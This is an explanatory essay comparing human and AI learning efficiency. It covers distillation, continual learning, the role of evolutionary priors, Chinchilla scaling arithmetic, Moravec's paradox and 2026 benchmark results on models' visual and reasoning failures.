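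Copying weights works only if the new model has the same architecture. When it doesn't, developers can use distillation, in which the new model learns from an older one's outputs. Suppose a text reads "The cat sat on the" and the next word is "mat". In ordinary pretraining, the new model learns only from the correct word, "mat". An older model might give "mat" a probability of 70%, "floor" 20% and "sofa" 10%. Training the new model to match those probabilities also teaches it which other words would have been sensible. Distillation can lose some of the older model's knowledge, and it can pass on its mistakes.

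Pope compares culture to distillation, because adults provide better training material than a child could find alone. He also mentions methods in which a language model rewrites text and then trains on the result. These methods resemble culture more than copying does, because the new learner has to relearn the material and a selection step can improve it. For example, a developer might have a model write 1,000 solutions, keep the 100 that pass a test, and train the next model on those.

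Reinforcement learning on long chains of reasoning complicates the comparison. A reader of Pope's essay asked whether it brings back the two-level process he had described in evolution, where a lot of inner activity happens for each outer change. If a model writes 1,000 attempts of 100,000 tokens each before its weights change, it produces 100 million tokens of reasoning per update. Pope counts 1.26 billion brain updates in a human generation, only about 13 times as many.

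Another reader pointed out two differences. Training can adjust the weights according to the contents of the reasoning, whereas selection can't adjust the genome according to what an animal saw or thought. The model also starts its next attempt with nearly everything it knew before, while a newborn animal has to learn again. Training still loses much of the detail in the reasoning, especially when the only signal is a score for the final answer, but far less is lost than when an animal dies.

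### Learning after release

Step 6 of Pope's argument is weaker once training ends. Developers normally keep a model's weights fixed while people use it, so anything the model learns in its context, such as how a company's software behaves, is unavailable in the next task unless the system has saved notes. Developers can train a later model on records of use, but they do this in batches and only with the records they choose to keep.

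AI does have a transmission gap here, and its size depends on how much models are used. If a million copies of a model each processed a million tokens a day, together they would process a trillion tokens a day. A year of that discarded experience would be nearly four times as large as a pretraining dataset of 100 trillion tokens. Some of it would be unusually valuable because it would show what worked in practice and what didn't. But the gap is far smaller than the factor of a billion that Pope finds in evolution.

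Research on continual learning tries to close this gap by updating a model from new experience without ruining what it already knows. It was still an active research problem in late 2026. EconoTimes' *DeepSeek Transcript Puts Continual Learning at Center of AI Research* (2026) describes a transcript of a May 2026 investor meeting at the Chinese AI company DeepSeek. The transcript, attributed to founder Liang Wenfeng, presents continual learning as central to the company's research and connects it with reaching AGI. DeepSeek has not officially confirmed the transcript.

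Researchers have made progress in narrower settings. NYU CDS's *Ying Wang introduces world model that keeps learning after training* (2026) describes a system for robots, which often face conditions that differ from those in training, such as changed lighting or an object that weighs less than expected. The system uses a world model, a network that predicts what will happen next, and adjusts to such mismatches while planning. Language models have also become better at learning within their context, as the late-2026 models that improved over ten board games did. Neither result is a general system that accumulates years of experience in its weights.

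Continual learning could have a larger effect in AI than in any animal. Two people who learn different things can't merge their brains, so each has to explain what they know to the other. Copies of a model start with the same weights, so a developer can combine the weight changes computed for each copy, as engineers already do when they spread one training run over thousands of chips. If this also worked for what copies learn in use, one copy's lesson could reach a million others in the next update.

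Some researchers therefore expect an abrupt jump when a general system first learns reliably from its own work. AlphaZero went from random play to superhuman play in days once its learning method worked. Others reply that board games are an unusually easy case, because the rules determine who won, and that developers already have weak versions of continual learning that they can improve step by step. Both outcomes are possible, and the comparison with evolution doesn't settle which will happen. How sudden the change is will depend on whether the new methods arrive gradually and how well models can tell good lessons from bad ones without a clear measure of success.

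## What evolution can and cannot explain about human and AI capability

In his Dwarkesh Podcast essay, Patel estimates that a person hears and reads 200 million words by adulthood, assuming about 2,000 words an hour. Leading AI models train on between 50,000 and a million times as many tokens. According to *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* (2026), an essay on the forum LessWrong, a person can become competitive at the game StarCraft II in well under a year, whereas the AI system AlphaStar learned from about 18 years of recorded human games and then played itself for another 13,300 years.

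Researchers call this a gap in sample efficiency, meaning how little data a learner needs to reach a given level of skill. A popular explanation is that evolution served as people's pretraining. The genome is too small to hold anything like a trained model's weights, but it could supply a prior, which is anything a learner starts with, before seeing data, that makes some conclusions easier to reach than others. It is hard to tell how much of the gap comes from what people inherit, how much comes from what they learned earlier in life, and how much comes from a better way of learning that brains may have.

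### How much prior knowledge is worth

Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, measured how much people rely on what they already know. They built a game in which the player must fetch a key and take it to a door, climbing ladders and avoiding spikes and an angry pink monster, but didn't tell players the goal. They also made new versions, most of which changed only the graphics, and recruited 120 new players for each.

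| Change to the game | Average minutes to finish | Average deaths |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| Ladders need an unusual sequence of key presses | 3.6 | 6 |
| Objects and ladders are plain coloured blocks | 4.3 | 11.1 |
| Empty space looks like platforms and ladders | 4.7 | 10.7 |
| Objects have misleading pictures, such as ice cream for spikes | 6.1 | 13.7 |
| Empty space looks solid, and no two platforms or ladders match | 7.6 | 14.8 |
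| Decoy blocks hide where the objects are | 7.7 | 20.2 |
| All these visual cues about objects are masked together | 20 | 40 |

In the hardest version, people moved almost at random, and many said they could finish only by memorising the layout. So many gave up that Dubey and colleagues raised the pay from $1 to $2.25. If the average covers only those who finished, it understates how hard this version was.

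Dubey and colleagues checked whether the masked games were just harder to see by testing a reinforcement-learning program with a curiosity reward on a smaller game of the same kind. Hiding the objects' meanings, the objects themselves or the usable surfaces made no significant difference to the program. It slowed down only when things that behaved alike no longer looked alike, probably because its convolutional architecture has a built-in assumption that similar patterns mean similar things. People therefore slowed down mainly because they could no longer use their knowledge.

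The same experiments show that this knowledge explains only part of the gap. On a small game with ordinary graphics, people needed about 3,000 inputs and the program about 4 million, over a thousand times as many. Masking the visual cues in the larger game slowed people only elevenfold, though they kept some advantages because they still knew that things fall and that the left arrow usually means left. Dubey and colleagues built a version with reversed gravity and scrambled keys, and struggled to finish it themselves even after playing hundreds of rounds of an earlier version.

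These results do not require the knowledge to be innate. Dubey and colleagues cite studies in which two-month-old babies expect objects to move as connected wholes, an expectation that could well be inherited. But babies start to group things by similarity only at three to five months, and recognise individual objects quickly and accurately only at 18 to 24 months. People also have to learn that keys open doors. The experiment is strong evidence that people bring a lot of prior knowledge to a new task, but much weaker evidence that they inherited it.

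A reader of the LessWrong essay mentions research in which researchers gave a program a human-like model of objects, physics, agents and goals, and it learned simple video games with nearly as little practice as people. As another reader points out, the program didn't use deep learning, so it can't show that deep learning is efficient. The result still suggests that a good prior can make an ordinary learning method look impressive.

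### Years of other experience

*Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* argues that most of the gap comes from unfair comparisons. A teenager who learns to drive in a few dozen hours has already spent about 16 years watching how objects and people move. A child who hears a word has usually encountered the thing it refers to, whereas a model trained only on text has to infer the meaning from other words.

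The essay estimates this extra data from the capacity of the optic nerves. Each nerve has about a million fibres, and each fibre carries roughly 10 bits per second. Since both eyes see much the same scene, the essay counts two eyes as 1.2, which gives 12 million bits per second. A child has been awake for 200 million seconds by the age of 12 and so has received 2.4 × 10¹⁵ bits. A text collection of 40 trillion tokens, at 4 bits each, contains 1.6 × 10¹⁴ bits. On this estimate, the child has had 15 times as much data as the model.

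Byrnes replied in the comments that people born blind, and deafblind people, are about as intelligent as everyone else. He thinks, without having checked the figures, that vision supplies more than 99% of the information reaching the brain, and vision and hearing together more than 99.5%. The remaining 0.5% would be about 1.2 × 10¹³ bits by age 12, or a thirteenth of the text collection. If so, a deafblind child develops normal intelligence from less raw data than a leading model is trained on.

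Blind people are very good evidence that the volume of visual data isn't what makes people intelligent. Deafblind people are weaker evidence, because few people are completely deaf and blind from birth, and the essay's guess for the other senses is far higher than Byrnes's. Patel adds that deaf people who sign and read take in far less than 200 million words. That isn't obvious, since a child with signing parents may see as much language as other children hear.

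Byrnes's argument is no evidence against evolution's role in human capability. Deafblind people inherit the same kind of brain as everyone else, so if experience matters less than the essay assumes, inheritance or the learning method must matter more.

Byrnes also doubts that earlier experience explains how quickly people learn to drive. If it did, a company could teach a general learning program to drive by letting it spend the equivalent of 18 years exploring virtual worlds, watching videos and reading, and then giving it 30 hours in a car. He says no existing program could learn to drive that way, and that someone would have done it if one could, because it would be much easier than what self-driving companies do.

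The essay's author gave a 60% chance that a much larger version of a known method could match human drivers after about two years of varied driving, and suspects that the main obstacle is the size of the car's computer. Tesla's Hardware 4 has 16 GB of memory, enough for about 32 billion parameters at 4 bits each. The human brain has at least 100 trillion synapses, about 3,000 times that number.

### The cost of each new skill

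Patel objects that companies still pay hundreds of experts to teach a pretrained model each new skill. This counts against both evolution and childhood as the explanation. He adds that models also practise far more than students do. A student may try a textbook problem once or twice, while a model in reinforcement learning gets far more problems and attempts each one hundreds or thousands of times.

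Sutskever made a related comparison on the Dwarkesh Podcast, between two hypothetical students of competitive programming. One practises for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique, while the other practises for 100 hours and also does well. Most people would expect the second to have the better career. Sutskever thinks today's models are like the first student, but more extreme.

Defenders of the models answer that human learning should be compared with how a model learns from context. A leading model can often pick up a new notation from one example, or use unfamiliar software correctly after reading the documentation once. Developers have also had little reason to use less data. Training on the same text up to four times works almost as well as training on an equal amount of new text, but new text has usually been cheaper.

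*Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* also describes programs that learn a model of their surroundings and practise inside it. One such program, EfficientZero V2, beats the average human score on a set of 26 Atari games after two hours of play, but its results vary widely between games. It beats people on 15 of them, while on *Private Eye*, where rewards are rare, it scores 100, compared with nearly 70,000 for people.

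Byrnes argues that the count should include imagined practice. AlphaZero played 40 million games against itself, and he would still consider that number important if all but a hundred of them had taken place inside the program's own model of the game. A person replaying a memory pays little attention to anything new, so for people, imagined practice replaces real experience more than it adds to it.

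These replies show that some of the inefficiency is a choice. But they don't explain why a model already trained on most of what people have written needs so many more worked examples of a new job than a graduate does, so I think Patel's objection stands on that point.

### Skills that evolution never selected for

Mathematics and programming are too recent for evolution to have built in an ability for them, so Sutskever takes people's success at them as a sign that people have a better way of learning. He told Patel that whatever makes people good at learning is more likely some basic principle and "probably not so much a complicated prior".

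Even a slow student learns school mathematics from very little data. As a rough estimate, 200 hours of lessons a year for 12 years, at 2,000 words an hour, comes to about 5 million words. A leading model's training text is millions of times larger.

But his argument also depends on people being reliable at these skills, and they are less reliable at them than at seeing. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, gave people 315 short tasks that need no special training. People got 84% of the image tasks right but 76% of those involving arithmetic, sorting or following rules exactly. When the task was to list the capital letters in a sentence, three out of four people missed a letter or added one.

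People may also be reusing much older abilities when they do mathematics, so Sutskever's argument can't show whether their advantage comes from a simple principle of learning or from a large collection of old abilities that happen to be useful.

### Whether a bigger brain explains it

Larger models need less data to reach the same performance, and the brain is larger than any model whose size is known. Patel compares its 100 trillion synapses with about 5 trillion parameters in a leading model. A formula from *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), the paper that introduced DeepMind's Chinchilla model, gives a way to test how much size could matter:

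L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data. The A term is the extra loss from having too few parameters, and the B term is the extra loss from having too little data.

The computation needed for training is about 6ND. For a fixed amount of it, a developer who raises N by 1% has to cut D by about 1%. At the best balance this trade no longer changes the loss, which means that

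αA/N^α = βB/D^β

so the parameter term is β/α times the data term. Now let N grow without limit. The parameter term disappears, and the data term can grow to 1 + β/α times its old size before the loss gets any worse. Since the data term varies as 1/D^β, the data needed falls by a factor of

(1 + β/α)^(1/β)

With the original values, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28, this is 1.82 raised to the power 3.57, or about 8.5. An infinitely large model could therefore replace 100 trillion tokens with about 12 trillion, which is still far more than the 200 million words a person learns from.

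The result depends little on the exact constants. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) found that the original fit had stopped too early and corrected the values to 0.348 and 0.366, which gives a factor of 7.1. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) used 0.353 for both, which gives the same factor. The saving is even smaller for a finite brain. Going from 5 trillion to 100 trillion parameters would cut the data by a factor of 4 to 4.5.

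Many models start out too small for their data because small models are cheaper to run, and for these the saving is much larger. With a tenth of the optimal number of parameters and ten times the data, the factor rises to between 160 and 200. This may explain much of the gap for self-driving cars, but it is still far too small to explain the gap in language.

Applying the formula to a brain assumes that a synapse does about as much as a parameter, that brains learn roughly as language models do, and that the formula holds far outside its tested range. The original models had between 70 million and about 16 billion parameters and trained on 5 to 500 billion tokens. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) reports that the formula's predictions get worse the further one extrapolates to larger training runs.

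The formula is also least accurate for models with very little data per parameter, and the brain is an extreme case. The best balance is about 20 tokens per parameter, while a person gets one word for every 500,000 synapses. Besiroglu and colleagues found that the formula fitted badly for the five runs with the fewest tokens per parameter, all below 0.4. Some of those models had losses up to 70% higher than others trained with similar computation. If anything, the formula underestimates the loss of giant models trained on very little data.

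Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, tested this directly with 200 million tokens, roughly the number of words a person encounters by adulthood. Simply enlarging the model soon stopped helping. Even when they tuned the number of passes through the data for each model size, a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million, because the larger model fitted accidental patterns in its training text.

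Kim and colleagues then used up to 30 times the usual weight decay, which pulls weights toward zero during training, and larger models became better again. Averaging the predictions of several separately trained models helped further. The researchers estimate that the ordinary method would need 5.17 times as much data to match the best combination. In *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026) find that replacing data with computation helps less and less as models and datasets grow.

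Patel concludes that people are on a different scaling curve. He is probably right, but brain size could still matter. With the stronger weight decay, the extra loss from limited size fell about in proportion to 1/N, compared with 1/N^0.34 in the Chinchilla formula. A change in method can therefore make extra size help much more, and the brain may have both a large network and a learning method that makes good use of it. Byrnes concedes that the picture of the brain as an enormous language model "hangs together", but he rejects it, partly because the circuits of the cortex look nothing like the layers of a transformer.

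### Moravec's paradox

Evolution might also explain which skills are hard for machines. In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that computers could easily match adults at checkers or intelligence tests but couldn't see or move as well as a one-year-old, a contrast now known as Moravec's paradox. He argued that animals have been seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, so selection has made them extremely good at both. Abstract thought may be less than 100,000 years old, and in his view it seems hard only because people are still bad at it.

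Erdil (2024), in *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, thinks a task's evolutionary age alone doesn't explain how well people do it compared with computers. Basic communication is old, yet computers exchange information far faster than people do. He adds the condition that doing the task better must have greatly helped survival or reproduction. An animal gains little from communicating well if the others around it can't, so selection on that skill was weak.

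He also explains that the paradox surprises people because we tend to judge how hard a task is by how much people differ at it. Mathematics looks hard because one mathematician can easily be ten times as productive as another, while walking across a cluttered room looks easy because nearly everyone can do it. That lack of variation may be a sign that selection has worked on walking for a very long time. In December 2024 Erdil predicted that AI would automate the abstract parts of mathematics and software engineering before the work of plumbers, mechanics and surgeons.

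The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan disputes the paradox in *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* (January 2026). He says nobody has tested it and that it mostly reflects which problems AI researchers find interesting. Many tasks are easy for both people and computers, such as tic-tac-toe or judging how bright an image is, and others, such as predicting stock prices, are hard for both. Researchers rarely discuss either kind, so the tasks they do discuss are mostly those on which people and machines differ.

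Narayanan also points out that computer vision was a standard example of Moravec's paradox until deep learning brought a breakthrough around 2012. He thinks the paradox gives false comfort about robots, because robotics could have a similar breakthrough. He also doubts that reasoning is a separate, easy skill. The early reasoning programs that Moravec admired worked only in narrow settings with fixed rules.

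### Mathematics, vision and robots in 2026

Mathematics has gone much as Erdil predicted. In October 2026 OpenAI published its models' proof of the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. Kelly and colleagues also mention computer-checked progress that year on the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow, and a reported formalization, in the proof-checking language Lean, of the generalized Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers.

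*Humanity's First Exam* tests how often capable models still fail at simple things. It has 544 questions in 136 groups of four, and the questions in a group differ only in details such as names or colours. The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. On the strictest measure, a model passes a group only if it answers all four versions correctly four times each, and the same five models averaged 86%. Even a model that is right 99% of the time has only an 85% chance of getting all 16 answers right.

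Visual perception caused 73% of the wrong answers. Models most often misjudged a position, direction or path in a picture, or miscounted objects. More reasoning time hardly helped. When Kelly and colleagues reduced the reasoning effort of Gemini 4 Carbon, its score on the strictest measure fell by 42 points on mathematical and rule-following tasks but by only 3 on vision. *HumanSightBench* (2026), which contains 2,876 visual questions that people find easy, also finds consistent weaknesses.

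Kelly and colleagues also ran something close to the test that Narayanan says was missing. They compared human and model accuracy on 19 types of task and found a correlation of −0.64, so the types that people found hardest tended to be easiest for the models. People did worst on logical deduction, which the models almost always got right.

This supports Moravec less than it appears to. A question could enter the exam only if at least one model had failed it and the failure looked absurd, the kind of selection Narayanan criticizes. In the exam, questions that all four human testers solved were no easier for the models than questions that only three solved. The visual weakness may also be temporary. On the strictest measure, Claude Fable 5.1 passed 31% of the vision groups and its successor, Fable 5.2, passed 62%. GPT-6.2 Astra passed 90%, close to its 98% on mathematical tasks.

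Robots are still the best example of the paradox. Patel wrote in June 2026 that millions of hours of demonstrations had not been enough for them to do complex, open-ended work. He adds that a person can learn to operate almost any robot arm remotely within hours, which suggests that the limitation is usually in the control rather than the machinery. Sutskever said in 2025 that robots can become dexterous after a huge amount of practice in simulation, but that learning a new skill quickly in the real world, as people do, seemed very far off.

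Driving fits Moravec's argument less well. It needs sight, quick reactions and a sense of what others will do, yet Waymo's cars have driven about 200 million miles on public roads without a driver, and Narayanan considers self-driving cars already much safer than human drivers. The order in which machines gained abilities also fits poorly, since they became good at recognising objects more than a decade before they could prove major theorems.

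The supply of training data explains much of this pattern without reference to evolution. The internet is full of text and code, and computers can check proofs and run programs, so developers can train a model on its own attempts without a person grading them. No comparable record exists of what hands feel and do, and training robots in the real world is slow and breaks things. Erdil's account includes both data and evolution, and the evidence so far doesn't separate their effects. A clearer test would be an evolutionarily old skill with abundant data and automatic checking. If machines were still unusually bad at it, the case for the evolutionary explanation would be much stronger.

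### Slow learning and high ability

A system that learns this inefficiently can still become very capable, because it can make up for the inefficiency with more practice. AlphaStar needed thousands of years of play and still reached the game's top rank. Patel imagines a person who has to read all the public code on GitHub before becoming a competent programmer. Nobody would train such a person, but a company can train a model that way once and then use it in billions of sessions.

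Suppose a skill takes a person 100 examples to learn and a model 100,000, and each example costs $50. Teaching the model then costs $5 million, which is 50 cents per use if customers use the skill 10 million times, but $5,000 per use if only one company needs it and uses it 1,000 times. Inefficient learning therefore matters most for work that is rare, local or quick to change, and for tasks where nobody can collect enough examples at any price. Patel thinks many jobs include a good deal of such work, and he would bet that demand for human software engineers will be higher in 2028 than it was in mid-2026.

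People who agree that something important is missing still draw opposite conclusions about the future. Byrnes guesses that the brain's method, once someone finds it, could train a human-level AI on a single gaming graphics card. Yarrow Bouchard, a writer on the Effective Altruism Forum, takes the same gap as a sign that such AI is far away, because nobody knows how to close it. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* rejects both views and predicts that most further savings in data will require extra computation. The size of the gap can't settle this disagreement, because it doesn't indicate how hard the missing ideas are to find.

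It is also a mistake to conclude from a model's high ability that it learns as people do. A proof of a famous conjecture is correct however much practice the prover needed, so it isn't evidence of sample efficiency. Producing one doesn't show that a model will be reliable at easier tasks, though it usually would for a person. In 8% of the wrong answers that Kelly and colleagues examined, the model had solved the well-known version of a puzzle, or accepted a false premise, instead of noticing the detail that made the question different. Someone who had learned the puzzle by understanding it would be less likely to do that, although people make the mistake too. When Kelly and colleagues asked four people about a treaty that never existed, three named a real one.
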